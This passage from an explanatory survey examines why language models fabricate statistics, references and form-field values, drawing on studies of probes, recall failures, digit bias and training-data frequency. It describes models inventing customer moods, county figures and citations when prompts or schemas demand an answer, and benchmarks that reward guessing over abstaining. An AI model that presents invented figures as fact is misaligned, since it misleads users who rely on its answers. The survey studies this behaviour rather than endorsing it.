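In those trials, none of the Claude models invented anything, even Sonnet. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in every required form, but not in every field. It made up the customer's mood in all 20 forms, because that field accepted only values from a list. The quotation field accepted any text, and there it wrote that no quote was available. When Usman supplied the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't simply refusing all forms.

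### Numeric fields

Like a list of moods, a field that accepts only a number leaves no room for a disclaimer. GPT-5.5 would probably put 3.9 in a required field for Van Buren County's unemployment rate, even if it would have said in prose that it had no figure. But no published study appears to have tested required numeric fields when the number is unavailable; PhantomFill covered moods, themes and quotations.

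This situation is fairly common. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation for a feature that makes replies follow a given form, says the model won't omit a required field. A post on the company's developer forum, *API rejects valid JSON schema*, quotes the documentation's further rule that every field must be required, although the form's designer can allow a field to be "null", an explicit blank. A model can therefore leave an unemployment rate blank only if the designer allowed "null" for that field.

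The closest test of a numeric demand is in *Depth and Autonomy* (2025), where researchers asked a model to list pieces of evidence and counted how many it made up. When asked for 1 to 10 items, the model invented about seven on average over 50 runs. When asked for 0 to 10, which allowed an empty list, it still invented about five. When the prompt explicitly described how to abstain, it returned no items in 99 of 100 runs. Four leading models all showed the problem to some degree. However, the study counted invented items, and a model may behave differently when the answer is itself a number.

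Two studies of data extraction allowed models to leave a number blank, and their results differ. In *Demystifying Funding* (2026), a model read documents about British research funding and recorded details such as amounts and durations. Its best set-up was 87.7% accurate and made 60 errors. In 47 of them it gave a value where the correct entry was a blank, and 26 of those values, about 5% of all entries, were entirely made up. It made the opposite mistake, leaving out a value that was there, only four times.

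*Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a system that did much better with medical records. It left 678 numerical fields empty, and reviewers agreed with 98.4% of those decisions. It filled in 213 others, and reviewers accepted 98.1% of the values, so at most about four could have been fabricated. In both studies the model was given the documents. A model can probably detect that a number is missing from a document more easily than it can detect that one is missing from its own memory.

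Scoring rules also matter when models fill in forms. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from business documents, gives credit for a blank where the document has no value and marks an invented value as wrong. Under the prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, models must fill a missing required field with a default, such as the first allowed value. To a reader who doesn't know this rule, the default looks like a value the model found in the image.

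Escape values also have a drawback, because models sometimes use them when they could have answered correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), when an "Unknown" option was added to a formal logic test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it on 42.4% of questions and its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 53.0%. On a medical exam, the model chose the option only 0.6% of the time. It still makes sense to let a field for a statistic accept a blank, but a blank doesn't prove that the model had nothing to report.

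### Would new scoring rules reach users?

People who ask for a statistic rarely say how much a mistake would matter to them. A model could follow every scoring rule stated in a test and still guess in conversation, where no one has stated a penalty.

Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but they consider it impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that a benchmark can use fairly arbitrary thresholds as long as it states them. They want it to measure whether a model answers and abstains appropriately at each threshold, which they call behavioral calibration. This is a reasonable way to design a test, but it leaves developers to decide how sure a model should be before it answers when the user hasn't said. Kalai and colleagues write that, under OpenAI's guidelines at the time, expressing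 uncertainty was better than giving confident information that might be wrong, but their summary gives no threshold.

A second objection is that developers might change their benchmarks but keep training models as before. Kalai and colleagues answer that the main benchmarks have to change, because a few good hallucination tests have little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing. Developers would then have a reason to use existing methods for reducing hallucinations. The Nature experiment doesn't test this prediction about how companies will behave.

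OpenAI's own SimpleQA figures suggest that accuracy-based rankings are less of an obstacle than the argument implies. The company's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on more than half the questions, with an accuracy two points below o4-mini's, even though accuracy still dominated the rankings when OpenAI released the model. Developers can evidently reduce guessing before the benchmarks change if they accept slightly lower accuracy, although the rankings make that choice less attractive.

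## Third view: the model fails to read out what it holds and writes a habitual number

According to the third view, a model often contains useful information about a county but doesn't use it in its answer. Instead, it writes a number it would also have written for many other counties. The first two views assume that a model that writes a wrong figure had no better information to use.

If a model has stored the right figure but writes a wrong one, the error is a failure of recall, not a fabrication. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the answer alone, so they have looked inside the models.

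### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers, the token's hidden state. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. To choose the next token, the model uses the last token's hidden state from the final layer, $h$. It multiplies $h$, number by number, with a list of weights $w_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and adds up the products to get the score that goes into softmax:

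$$\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$$

Information in an earlier layer affects the answer only if later layers pass it on to $h$, and even then it may not change which token is most probable.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a quantity from hidden states. To build one for unemployment, they collect the hidden states for some counties whose rates they know and find the weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in each hidden state that comes closest to those rates. Then they apply the same weighted sum to other counties. If the estimates are good, the hidden states contain information about unemployment, whatever the language model writes when asked.

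### Probes against written answers

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), all at the Bank of England, made this comparison for official statistics in *Revealing economic facts*. They gathered nine variables for each of 3,142 US counties, and similar data for 401 German districts, 374 UK districts and 244 EU regions, all for 2019. They also gathered nine variables, such as total assets, for 1,986 listed American companies in 2022.

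The researchers gave each model an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and recorded the number it wrote next. This wording leaves the model almost no room to decline to answer. For the main results, they also trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the sentence's last token, in layer 25 of Llama 3 8B. They always tested the probe on counties in states it had not seen in training, so it couldn't do well just by learning which states have high unemployment.

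The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the answers put the counties in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is random. The answers can therefore score well even if none of them is exactly right.

On common statistics such as population and the unemployment rate, the written answers did as well as the probe or better. The probe did much better on less common ones, such as the share of a county's mortgages at least 90 days overdue or the number of government employees in a German district. Across the county and company variables, the probe's correlation was on average 0.16 higher than that of the written answers for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, and the gap was larger for smaller models. With only 50 labelled training examples, the probe beat the written answers on nearly all variables.

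The model wrote the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, so it had evidently memorized those figures. On other variables, its written answers clustered on a few values. These weren't simply state averages, because the model usually wrote several different values within a state. The probe's estimates did not cluster, but they did not match the true values exactly either.

A model can write the same number for many counties even if it has some information about each. Suppose it gives one county a 40% chance of a rate that starts with 3, a 35% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 5. It gives another county a 40% chance of 3, a 35% chance of 2 and a 25% chance of 4. If the program always picks the most probable token, it writes "3" for both counties. The average first digit is 3.85 for one and 2.9 for the other, and a probe could detect that difference. This may partly explain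 the clusters, although Buckmann and colleagues did not test it.

Buckmann and colleagues found that reasoning at length before answering did not consistently improve a model's answers. They compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, which was built from it and trained to reason at length. QwQ used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5. The reasoning helped substantially on the three county variables where Qwen 2.5 had done worst. A probe on Qwen 2.5 beat the written answers of both models on most variables.

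The reasoning could also contain doubtful figures. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ gave the national rate as around 3–4% and as around 1.8% in the same answer. It hedged both times, but a model that reasons from poorly recalled figures can only produce another estimate.

### Stored figures and good estimates

Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say". That is fair if knowing includes being able to estimate, but it is much less certain that the models had stored the missing statistics.

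A probe could estimate Van Buren County's unemployment rate at 3.8%, close to the true 3.6%, even if the model has no record of the rate. The model's hidden state might reflect that the county is small, rural and in Tennessee, and a probe trained on 50 other counties can learn what unemployment tends to be in places like that. The link between rural counties and their unemployment may have come from those 50 labelled examples, so the close estimate doesn't establish that the model failed to express something it knew. Buckmann and colleagues themselves write of "generalised" knowledge, which could inform an estimate even if the exact figure never appeared in the training data.

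Some of their further experiments help to distinguish stored figures from estimates. In one, they trained a probe on hidden states from a prompt that contained only the name of the county or company. For companies, this worked as well on most variables as a prompt that named the statistic. The hidden state is unlikely to contain a retrieved figure for total assets if the prompt never mentions them, so the probe was probably estimating from general features of the company. For regions, naming the statistic improved the results. The model may have retrieved something specific to the question, or it may only have made the relevant features of the place more prominent in the hidden state.

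They also tried to estimate each statistic with a small neural network trained on all the other statistics in the same dataset. If the hidden states contained every figure in one common format, a network that had learned to extract incomes and life expectancies should also be able to extract mortgage arrears. The network's estimates were mostly worse than the model's written answers. This is evidence against a common format, though a model could still store different statistics in different ways.

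Buckmann and colleagues trained a probe on figures for whole states and used it to estimate figures for counties. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's written answers on most variables, but it ranked the counties by population worse than chance, even though the same model could write many of those populations exactly. This happened only with Llama models. A probe can therefore fail on figures that the model clearly has, while giving good estimates of others that it may never have stored.

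A model's familiarity with a name can look like knowledge of a number. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often the names of 215 countries and territories appear in an open model's training data. On logarithmic scales, the counts had a correlation of 0.62 with the areas of those places. If a hidden state reflects how common a name is, a probe could rank countries by size fairly well even if the model hasn't stored any areas. Language models seem to use this shortcut themselves. Early in training, the models in the study tended to pick the more frequently mentioned country when asked which of two was larger. In small models trained for the purpose, this tendency weakened later but never quite disappeared.

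One experiment by Buckmann and colleagues does support the idea that a model's written answers are less accurate than its hidden states allow. They trained a network on the model's written answers for a statistic, errors included, along with true values for other statistics. The network's estimates correlated better with the true values than the written answers did, by 7.2 percentage points on average, although it had seen no true values for that statistic. The network could do this because it averages out errors across counties with similar hidden states.

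The loss affects the quality of estimates, however, and a better estimate is still not a record. If a model could write the probe's 3.8% instead of a habitual 4.3%, its errors would shrink, but it would still have to call the figure an estimate. (Researchers have also used probes to read how uncertain a model is about a number, which would help with such a reply.)

### Right in one wording and wrong in another

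A better sign that a model has stored a fact is that it answers correctly when someone rewords the question. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, an early study of Llama 2 7B Chat. They wrote up to four wordings of the question for each of several types of fact, such as capitals and professions, and selected facts that the model got right in one wording and wrong in another.

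The model could complete "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. When given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued with "not clear from the provided biographical information". Jiang and colleagues counted this as an error, so their error count includes abstentions as well as false answers.

They used the logit lens to see what happened inside the model. This method applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer to find out which token the model would write if it stopped there. At the best layer for each type of fact, the right token ranked first in 31% of the failures on average and in 78% of the successes. So in most failures, the model never retrieved the answer. In some, the right token gained probability in the middle layers and lost it in later ones. These recall failures were only weakly related to how many people had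 looked up the subject on Wikipedia, so rarity can't fully explain them.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined more models with stricter controls. They asked eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, 500 factual questions on topics such as birthplaces and authors. They compared the first token of the right answer with up to eight decoys in the middle and later layers, and called it readable if it scored higher than all of them. The decoys came from the answers to other questions of the same type, such as other cities for a birthplace.

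The logit lens recovered the right token in 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model. A corrected version of the lens recovered it in 33% to 43%, and a trained probe in 27% to 31%. A random choice among nine candidates would be right 11% of the time, and a control probe trained on random labels scored 10% to 15%. The three methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of them. The model therefore retains some information about the right answer in a sizeable minority of its errors, but the size of that minority depends on the method.

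Ruscio and Thompson then changed the final hidden state so that it supported the right answer as strongly as in a typical success. This made the right first token the top-ranked one in 83% to 92% of the failures. Because the researchers had supplied the answer themselves, this result doesn't prove that the model nearly had it. The change also worked no better on readable failures than on the rest. Only 31% to 38% of the full answers were right, because a correct first token often led to a wrong name.

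The study's evidence from different wordings is stronger. For each model, the researchers found between 18 and 45 pairs of prompts in which the model answered the same question correctly in one format but not in another. They copied the last token's hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. The model then chose the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the hidden state came from a different question. In these cases the model could retrieve the fact, and the format of the prompt determined whether it did.

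Neither study covered statistics, and both methods would be harder to apply to them. If an answer's first token is a digit, being able to read that token from the model is weak evidence that the model holds the full figure. Of the 15 plausible rates for Van Buren County, from 3.2% to 4.6%, eight start with 3 and seven with 4, so a model with no record of the rate would still get the first digit right about half the time.

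Rewording is also less reliable for numbers. A model that guesses among those 15 rates has about a 24% chance of hitting the right one at least once in four independent attempts:

$$1 - \left(\frac{14}{15}\right)^4 \approx 0.24$$

Applied to county rates, this test would therefore count many lucky guesses as stored figures. A fairer test would use numbers with many digits, such as populations, which are hard to guess correctly.

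### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Failed recall explains why the answer lacks the right figure, but not why the model gives a figure at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a possible mechanism, based on work with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Anthropic's researchers identified groups of internal signals that stand for particular concepts, and traced how these signals affect one another. They found that Claude declines to answer by default, because one set of signals, active unless suppressed, leads it to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name activates other signals that suppress this set, so Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, the basketball player, but declines one about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise.

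The researchers confirmed this by artificially activating the signals for a known answer, which made Claude reply fairly consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the name may still switch off the default. The model then writes a plausible falsehood.

Statistics seem especially open to this kind of misfire. Los Angeles County and the unemployment rate are both very familiar, but nobody measured the county's rate for October 2025. If familiarity with the place is enough to suppress the default, the model will write a number anyway. Checking for the particular figure would prevent this mistake, but Anthropic's account suggests that the check can respond to the name alone.

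Unlike rarity, this mechanism predicts that if neither county has a figure for a given month, a model will fabricate one more often for Los Angeles County than for Van Buren County, because the name is more familiar. Anthropic did not test this. Its examples involve people rather than places or numbers, and its researchers say their method captures only a fraction of the computation in even a short prompt. For statistics, the mechanism is so far only a reasonable hypothesis.

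It also fits with the second view, since the default appears to come from training against hallucination. Older models without such training had little to suppress. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked the Pythia models, an open family, to complete lists of facts about invented subjects, such as 25 manga by an artist who doesn't exist. The models never abstained. Those with fewer than a billion weights invented about 15% of their answers and mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more than 30%. Making early models more capable thus led them to produce convincing falsehoods instead of obvious nonsense.

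### Which number the model writes

Once a model has started to answer without a record, the number has to come from somewhere. One candidate is the frequency of digits in the training data. In many collections of real figures, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit $d$:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

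By this formula, 30.1% of numbers start with 1 and only 4.6% with 9.

Shao and colleagues found that digits in a 22.4-terabyte training corpus for open models closely follow this law. To test whether language models had picked up the pattern, they assembled seven kinds of arithmetic and algebra problems, with more than 1,000 examples of each. They chose the problems so that all ten digits appeared equally often in the right answers, so an unbiased model should write each digit about 10% of the time.

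Shao and colleagues tested six open models, and all of them wrote too many low digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were clearly too rare. The bias was stronger in the first incorrect digit of each wrong answer, where the distribution came close to Benford's law. This suggests that a model favors common digits most when the problem gives it the least guidance. The researchers left Llama 3.1 8B out of this part of the analysis because it writes several digits as a single token.

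The preference for 1 emerged mostly in the last few layers. Shao and colleagues traced it to individual neurons, the units within a layer, that push the model towards particular digits. To test whether these neurons cause errors, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly favoured 1, in four models and on four types of problem. The models then wrote fewer 1s; on one task, Mistral-7B's share of 1s fell from 21.6% to 10.7%.

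Accuracy hardly changed, ranging from 1.4 percentage points worse to 1.3 points better. On linear equations, the intervention corrected about 5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, so it must have turned more than 4% from right to wrong. The neurons clearly affect which digits the models write, but they explain few of the errors. Shao and colleagues say that proving a link to the training data would require experiments during training.

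All of this evidence comes from reasoning problems, in which the prompt contains everything needed to find the answer. We can only infer that digit bias also shapes invented statistics. The inference seems plausible, because a model with no record of a statistic has even less guidance than one that has made a mistake partway through a calculation. But the kind of statistic requested still gives the model some guidance about likely values. Unemployment rates, for example, mostly lie within a narrow range, so a model that has learned this will habitually write a typical rate, starting with 3 or 4 much more often than with 1.

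A preference for low digits is not always a fault. County populations range from hundreds to millions, and figures spread this widely tend to follow Benford's law, so 1 is usually the best choice if a model has to guess the first digit of a population.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, describe a more general fallback, on the overall frequency of each token in the training data. They found that one direction in the space of hidden states encodes these frequencies, and that a model's output can be split into two factors:

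$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(v)^{\lambda} \times L(v)$$

Here $p_{\text{freq}}(v)$ is the token's overall frequency, $L(v)$ reflects the context, and $\lambda$ measures how heavily the model relies on frequency. In Wikipedia articles, $\lambda$ was high at the beginning and fell as the model had more context. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. It was generally lower in larger models, and lower in models with extra training in reasoning or mathematics than in the models they were built from.

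The most frequent tokens are punctuation marks and articles, which make no sense after "the unemployment rate was", so overall frequency can only affect the choice between digits there. If "1" is 6.6 times as common as "9", as Benford's law predicts for first digits, then frequency alone makes "1" about 2.6 times as likely as "9" when $\lambda$ is 0.5 ($6.6^{0.5} \approx 2.6$), but only 1.2 times as likely when $\lambda$ is 0.1. If $\lambda$ continues to fall as models grow, this source of digit bias should fade in the largest ones.

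Liu and colleagues speculate that models may also have narrower fallbacks for when they are sure what type of token comes next but not which one. A fallback for numerals would be close to the mechanism proposed in the third view, but they did not test for one. They also suggest that $\lambda$ could help detect hallucinations, though they have not tried it.

Removing the frequency bias probably wouldn't restore the right figure. Ruscio and Thompson found that the model's average final state already favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of the failures, and that this bias was related to how common the tokens were. But when they removed the component linked to frequency, the right token ranked first in only 2% to 5% of the failures, because it lacked support of its own.

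County unemployment rates would be a good test of digit bias in invented statistics. The digit after the decimal point should be spread fairly evenly in the published rates, and the usual range of rates does little to favor one digit over another. If digit bias matters, made-up rates should end in 1 or 2 more often than in 8 or 9. The clusters that Buckmann and colleagues found would need a different explanation, because a bias toward low digits doesn't make a model repeat the same few numbers.

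## How closely fabrication follows the frequency of a fact in training data

If rarity fully explained fabricated figures, models would fabricate more often when fewer training documents contained the true value. Testing this requires knowing how often a figure appears in the training data and how often a model makes one up when it has no record of the true value. Most studies estimate how often the figure appears and use wrong answers as a substitute for fabrications.

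### Counting the documents that record a fact

One way to estimate how often a fact appears in training data is to count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for 2.1 terabytes of training text, using an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that name both Dante and Florence. They then read one such document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant, so the number of documents that record a fact may be only about a third of the count.

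The number of documents that mention the subject predicts accuracy less well than the number that mention both the subject and the answer. Among questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number mentioning either one alone did not correlate with accuracy.

The method is hard to apply to statistics, because an entity linker has an entry for Florence but not for 3.6%. Kandpal and colleagues dropped all questions where the linker found no entity in the answer, so their results must be mostly about names.

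A second method is to search the training data for exact phrases. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed index of Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus behind the open OLMo models, to count how often every known name of each entity appeared. About two thirds of the entities appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. An exact search can handle numbers, but it misses every other wording of the same fact. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) searched a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens for every run of five tokens in the questions from a standard test. The corpus did not contain 44% of these runs, even though many were ordinary phrases.

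Suppose someone wants to count the documents that give Van Buren County's unemployment rate as 3.6%. A search for "3.6%" returns a huge number of unrelated pages. Adding the county's name brings up pages about the Van Buren Counties in Arkansas, Iowa and Michigan. The search also misses an article that gives the rate as "under 4%", and may miss a table with the county's name in a heading and the number many rows below.

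Official figures also change after publication. In the sample used by *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of economic forecasting, statisticians had revised 58% of monthly US unemployment rates and 97% of consumer price index values at least once. A search for the current value would miss any article that printed an earlier one.

Some quantities have several correct values at once. In *Right Number, Wrong State*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Sources may give a limit with or without a five-point allowance, many limits change over time, and the 51 places share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit. GPT-5.6 consistently gave what appeared to be another state's limit in 47 of 153 cases, but only 25 remained after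 Feng excluded answers that matched the state's own earlier or alternative values. When asked about parents in Oklahoma, for instance, Claude gave 41%, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Anyone counting how often a figure appears in training data would find the same coincidental matches.

The training data of commercial models are secret, so many researchers estimate how often a fact appears there from a proxy, such as views of the subject's Wikipedia page. But page views measure interest in the subject and are a poor guide to how often a particular figure appears. People may look up Van Buren County because they want to visit its waterfalls, even if hardly anyone has written about its unemployment rate.

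### Early evidence on names and arithmetic

Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question is strongly related to the number of training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Greater difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

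They also tested whether these documents caused the model's higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a corpus of web text, picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of one of those questions, and trained the model again from scratch. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many such documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, because the first model had mostly failed on them too.

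This is the best evidence that a lack of documents causes gaps in a model's knowledge. But the experiment removed all the relevant documents at once, so it can't show how many times a county's rate must appear before a model retains it.

In the same year, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as their proxy. They put 14,000 questions about people, places and works to ten models. The correlation between a subject's popularity and a right answer was only about 0.1 for one of the smallest models and about 0.4 for the version of GPT-3 that did best. Larger models mainly did better on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, GPT-3 got 19% right and a model with 6 billion weights 15%. (Kandpal and colleagues found that size helped considerably with rare facts as well.)

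Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with a subject's popularity when they asked who directed a film. When they asked which country something was in, accuracy was high regardless of popularity, probably because a name often suggests the country. Some statistics are just as easy to guess. A model can answer that 100% of people in Luxembourg have electricity without ever having seen the figure.

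In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each whole number appears in the training data of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and tested the model's arithmetic. Given two worked examples, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first factor was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. It was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the data.

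Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not account for the whole gap. The study is also only indirectly relevant to fabrication, because the answer to 23 times 18 can be worked out from the question, unlike a county's unemployment rate.

None of these three studies separated false answers from abstentions. They measured how often a model answered correctly, and their prompts, which consisted of questions and short answers, gave it little reason to say it didn't know.

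### Invented references in 38 models

Academic references, like statistics, are exact and easy to check, and a model can invent one that looks right. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas. An automated system searched scholarly databases for each reference. When the researchers compared its results with human reviewers' judgments, they found that it had never accepted an invented reference as real. The final score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how well the details match a real work and whether that work is on topic.

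As a proxy for frequency, Smith and colleagues used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature. They fitted the scores of 16 open models with a simple formula:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights in the model, in billions, and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. Take a model with 405 billion weights. For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the sum in brackets is

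$$1.48 \times 2.61 + 0.46 \times 6.08 - 5.19 \approx 1.47$$

which gives a score of 0.81. For rural school dropout, with 32 works, the sum is −0.64 and the score 0.35.

In the formula, the sum rises slowly with frequency. Multiplying the literature on a topic by about 1,600 raises it only as much as making the model ten times larger.

Model size explained 42% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency explained a further 18%. The remaining 40% is partly due to differences in how developers trained models of the same size. Some of it may also arise because the proxy for frequency counts works on a whole topic, not mentions of a particular paper. Citation counts are a closer measure of those mentions. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version, so the larger model could recall less famous work.

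Models with little to recall reused stock names and titles. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith for a first author in all 24 topics. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science cited the same 1971 book with different years. This closely resembles the habitual numbers described by the third view.

The prompt asked for ten references and forbade commentary. The models refused one of 912 requests. The prompt therefore strongly encouraged a model that could recall only four papers on a topic to make up six, and the study can't show how many it would have invented if it had been allowed to list fewer than ten. Smith and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether their formula holds for numerical facts.

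### Official statistics for 200 countries

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models on official statistics from the World Bank. The test covered 11 indicators, including population, unemployment, carbon dioxide emissions per person and the share of people with access to electricity. The researchers asked each model for every indicator in about 200 countries, a total of 2,225 questions per model. The models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4, Gemini and several versions of Llama 2. The researchers instructed them to reply with only the number and included an example for Switzerland in the prompt. They used the average of the past three years as the true value.

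The error is the difference between the answer and the true value, divided by the larger of the two, which keeps it between 0 and 1. An answer of 4.3% for a true rate of 3.6% has an error of 0.7/4.3, or 0.16.

| Group of countries | Mean error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High-income countries | 0.346 |
| Low-income countries | 0.480 |

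The World Bank's North America region includes only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, but the average error for Europe and Central Asia is almost the same. The 15 countries with the smallest errors all had high incomes, and the 15 with the largest all had low incomes. Every model's error differed by at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions.

Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that the availability of training data plays a large role, but they did not measure it, and some of their observations complicate the idea. The World Bank's tables cover nearly every country, and they think many models probably saw these tables in training. If models had learned only from the tables, no country should have had much of an advantage, so differences in error between countries would have to come from other documents. Yet a country's error correlated only weakly with its population (−0.14) or its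 GDP (−0.19), although people presumably write more about countries with large populations or economies.

Part of the gap may come from measuring error relative to the size of the figures. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. The same miss of 0.1 tonnes for a country that emits 15 tonnes gives an error below 0.01. Emissions were among the indicators that seemed to drive the disparities. Some values for rich countries are also easy to guess, such as full access to electricity. Poor countries could therefore have larger errors even if the models had no record for any country.

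The 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank are the clearest signs of fabrication. Their mean error was 0.465, and answers that seemed to cite a source were no more accurate than the rest. But some may have been real figures with the wrong label. One was far off for the year it cited but within 4% of the value for the following year.

The study can't show whether models fabricated more often for poor countries, because the researchers excluded the roughly 11% of replies that contained no usable number, including abstentions. If the models abstained more often on Chad than on France, the averages wouldn't reflect it.

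### Recent models

The strongest models of 2026 are still far more accurate on some countries' statistics than on others'. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions, nearly all about demographic and health statistics, and asked each one about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 got 28% or 29% right for Nigeria and 66% to 79% for the other two countries.

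Afolabi and colleagues compared the two rich countries, the United States and Britain, to test whether online prominence could explain the 30-point gap between them and Nigeria. The United States has a much larger presence on the web than Britain, yet the eight models in the study averaged 50.2% on American questions and 49.2% on British ones. The researchers conclude that prominence can't explain the gap with Nigeria.

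That seems too strong. Prominence could matter a great deal up to some level and very little above it. The test's design may also have widened the gap. One survey report supplied the answers to 81 of the Nigerian questions, so a model that hadn't learned that report would fail most of the test. The researchers also used an AI research assistant to look up the British and American answers before checking them by hand, which may have favored figures that are easy to find online.

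Comparing different types of question about the same countries is more informative, because a country's prominence can't explain the differences in accuracy. When Afolabi and colleagues asked their best model about all 54 African countries, it got 98% of politics questions right, 96% of culture questions and 26% of statistics questions, though the politics and culture questions may have been easier to guess. Afolabi and colleagues cite a similar split in LocalBench, a test about American counties, where accuracy was 56.8% on narrative questions and below 15.5% on numerical ones. Page views for a place are therefore likely to be a particularly poor proxy for how often a fact appears in training data when the fact is a number.

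The grading counted refusals as wrong answers, so these results measure what models know, not how often they fabricate. Feng's Medicaid questions show how much the two can differ. The income limits for parents, as a percentage of the poverty line, change nearly every year, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 got only 21% and 28% of them right. But for about a quarter of the states, each model twice gave the state's own limit from an earlier year. If the models were recalling those limits, their answers were outdated rather than invented. An old limit may well appear in more documents than the current one, and frequency would then favor the wrong answer.

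### Weak and missing correlations

Zhang and colleagues tested two open models and found that counts of relevant phrases in the training data gave only a weak warning of fabrication on general-knowledge questions. They searched nearly all of the models' training data, leaving out only a small set of books for copyright reasons. The frequency of the question's wording scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the signal separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The probability the model had assigned to its own answer was a better guide.

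Adding frequency to the other signal raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one test, and from 58.8% to 72.7% on a smaller and noisier one.

The frequency of the answer was sometimes misleading. Very common answers were often wrong because the model had written stock text, such as the "Q:" that introduces a question. The problem would probably be worse with statistics, because "3.6%" is common in any large corpus, whether or not it is the right rate for a given county.

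Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, found almost no relationship between fabrication and how often a fact appears in training data. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 passages from hospital discharge notes with the medical terms marked, and asked for each term's code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. These codes are long numbers, so a model that doesn't remember one can easily make up something similar. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models supplied did not exist in the catalogue.

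The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models gave it a non-existent code was −0.0386. There were enough data points to be confident that the correlation was real, but it was far too weak to be useful for prediction.

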